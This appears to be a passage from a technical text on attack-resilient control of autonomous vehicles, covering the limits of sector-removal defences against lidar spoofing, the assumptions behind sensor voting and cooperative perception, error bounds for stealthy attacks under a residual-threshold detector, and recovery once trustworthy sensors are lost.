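The controller cuts the scan into equal sectors and removes one, and the proof assumes that a single sector contains all the false points. If the sectors are 16° wide and don't overlap, an 8° attack at a random angle crosses a boundary half the time, and removing one sector then leaves some false points behind. Overlapping sectors, like the overlapping masks in PatchCleanser, would solve this. If a 16° sector starts every 8°, one always contains the whole attack.

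The map is a more basic limitation. The controller treats any large difference between the scan and the map as an error or an attack. If a crane arrived after the map was made, its lidar points look like a spoofed obstacle, and the controller may remove them. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the designers know the safe region in advance. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues leave moving obstacles to future work, so the proof doesn't apply to a road with pedestrians, where the lidar's main task is to find objects that aren't on any map.

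The third assumption depends on what counts as one sensor. Both camera and lidar missed the altered traffic cone, so a single attack defeated two different kinds of sensor. Three cameras that look at the same printed patch may fail together, and taking the median of their reports would then not help. A false reading from one sensor can also disrupt another, as when false motion data blurs the camera image. Two of the seven attack routes that Xu and colleagues identify work this way. A designer who sets s = 1 therefore has to show that one attack can't disturb two sensors, either directly or through the vehicle's reactions.

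Other vehicles could supply additional sensors. If five cars measured the distance to the same obstacle and shared their results, the median would tolerate two false reports. But five cars seldom have a clear view of the same obstacle, and an attacker might send reports under several cars' names. A deceptive object by the road could also fool every car that runs the same software. Cooperative perception therefore needs its own threat model, with an assumed limit on how many participants one attacker can control or deceive.

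### When the attacker reaches every sensor

If the attacker controls all the sensors, a proof must limit the attack by something other than the number of compromised sensors. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker wants to avoid setting off an alarm. The detector raises an alarm when the residual exceeds a threshold ν, so the attacker may choose any false readings that keep the residual below ν.

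The limit on the residual also limits the damage if the machine is stable without control. Take a machine whose state x follows dx/dt = −x + d, where the disturbance d is at most 0.1. Its sensor has noise of up to 0.1, and its estimator corrects the estimate at a rate equal to the residual. In normal operation, the estimation error e follows

de/dt = −2e + d − noise,

so it never exceeds 0.2/2 = 0.1 if it starts within that range. The residual then stays below 0.2, and a threshold of 0.2 causes no false alarms. An attacker can replace the residual with any value a up to that threshold, and the error then follows

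de/dt = −e + d − a,

which allows it to reach 0.3. A proof that assumed an error of at most 0.1 would no longer apply, but a proof with a bound of 0.3 would hold during the attack. If the designers lowered the threshold to 0.1, the attacker could cause an error of only 0.2, but the detector would sometimes raise false alarms.

Stafström and colleagues prove that their bound on the error under attack is at least as large as the normal bound when the threshold never causes false alarms. In their example, a larger error under attack can disable a safety filter that relies on the normal bound. They propose designing the estimator to react less strongly to the residual, which limits the attacker's influence but can make the estimate less accurate in normal operation.

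As with the stealthy attacks described earlier, the error has no limit if the machine diverges without control. Stafström and colleagues suggest stabilising such a machine with a local controller, but that controller needs sensor data that the attacker can't alter. The designers would again have to assume that at least some sensors are safe.

### Recovering after an attack

In the 2025 method by Tan and colleagues, a sensor whose reading too few others support must be under attack, so the controller can exclude it from all later calculations. Their theorem also covers a machine that is already outside its safe set. The machine moves back towards the set as long as the controller keeps finding commands that satisfy the barrier condition. This helps a car that has drifted towards the edge of its lane, but not one that has already collided with something.

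If no trustworthy sensors remain, a recovery controller can predict the current state from the last reliable estimate and the commands sent since then. The error bound then has to grow with time. If a car's speed is uncertain by 0.5 m/s, a distance known to within 2 m is known only to within 4.5 m after five seconds. The car has to reach a safe stop before the bound becomes so large that the proof fails.

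The last reliable estimate must also date from before the attack. If an attack can go unnoticed for up to three seconds, the controller has to start from an estimate at least three seconds old and allow for the error that has built up since. A recovery proof therefore needs a limit on how long detection can take, and no such limit exists for an attack that no detector can find.
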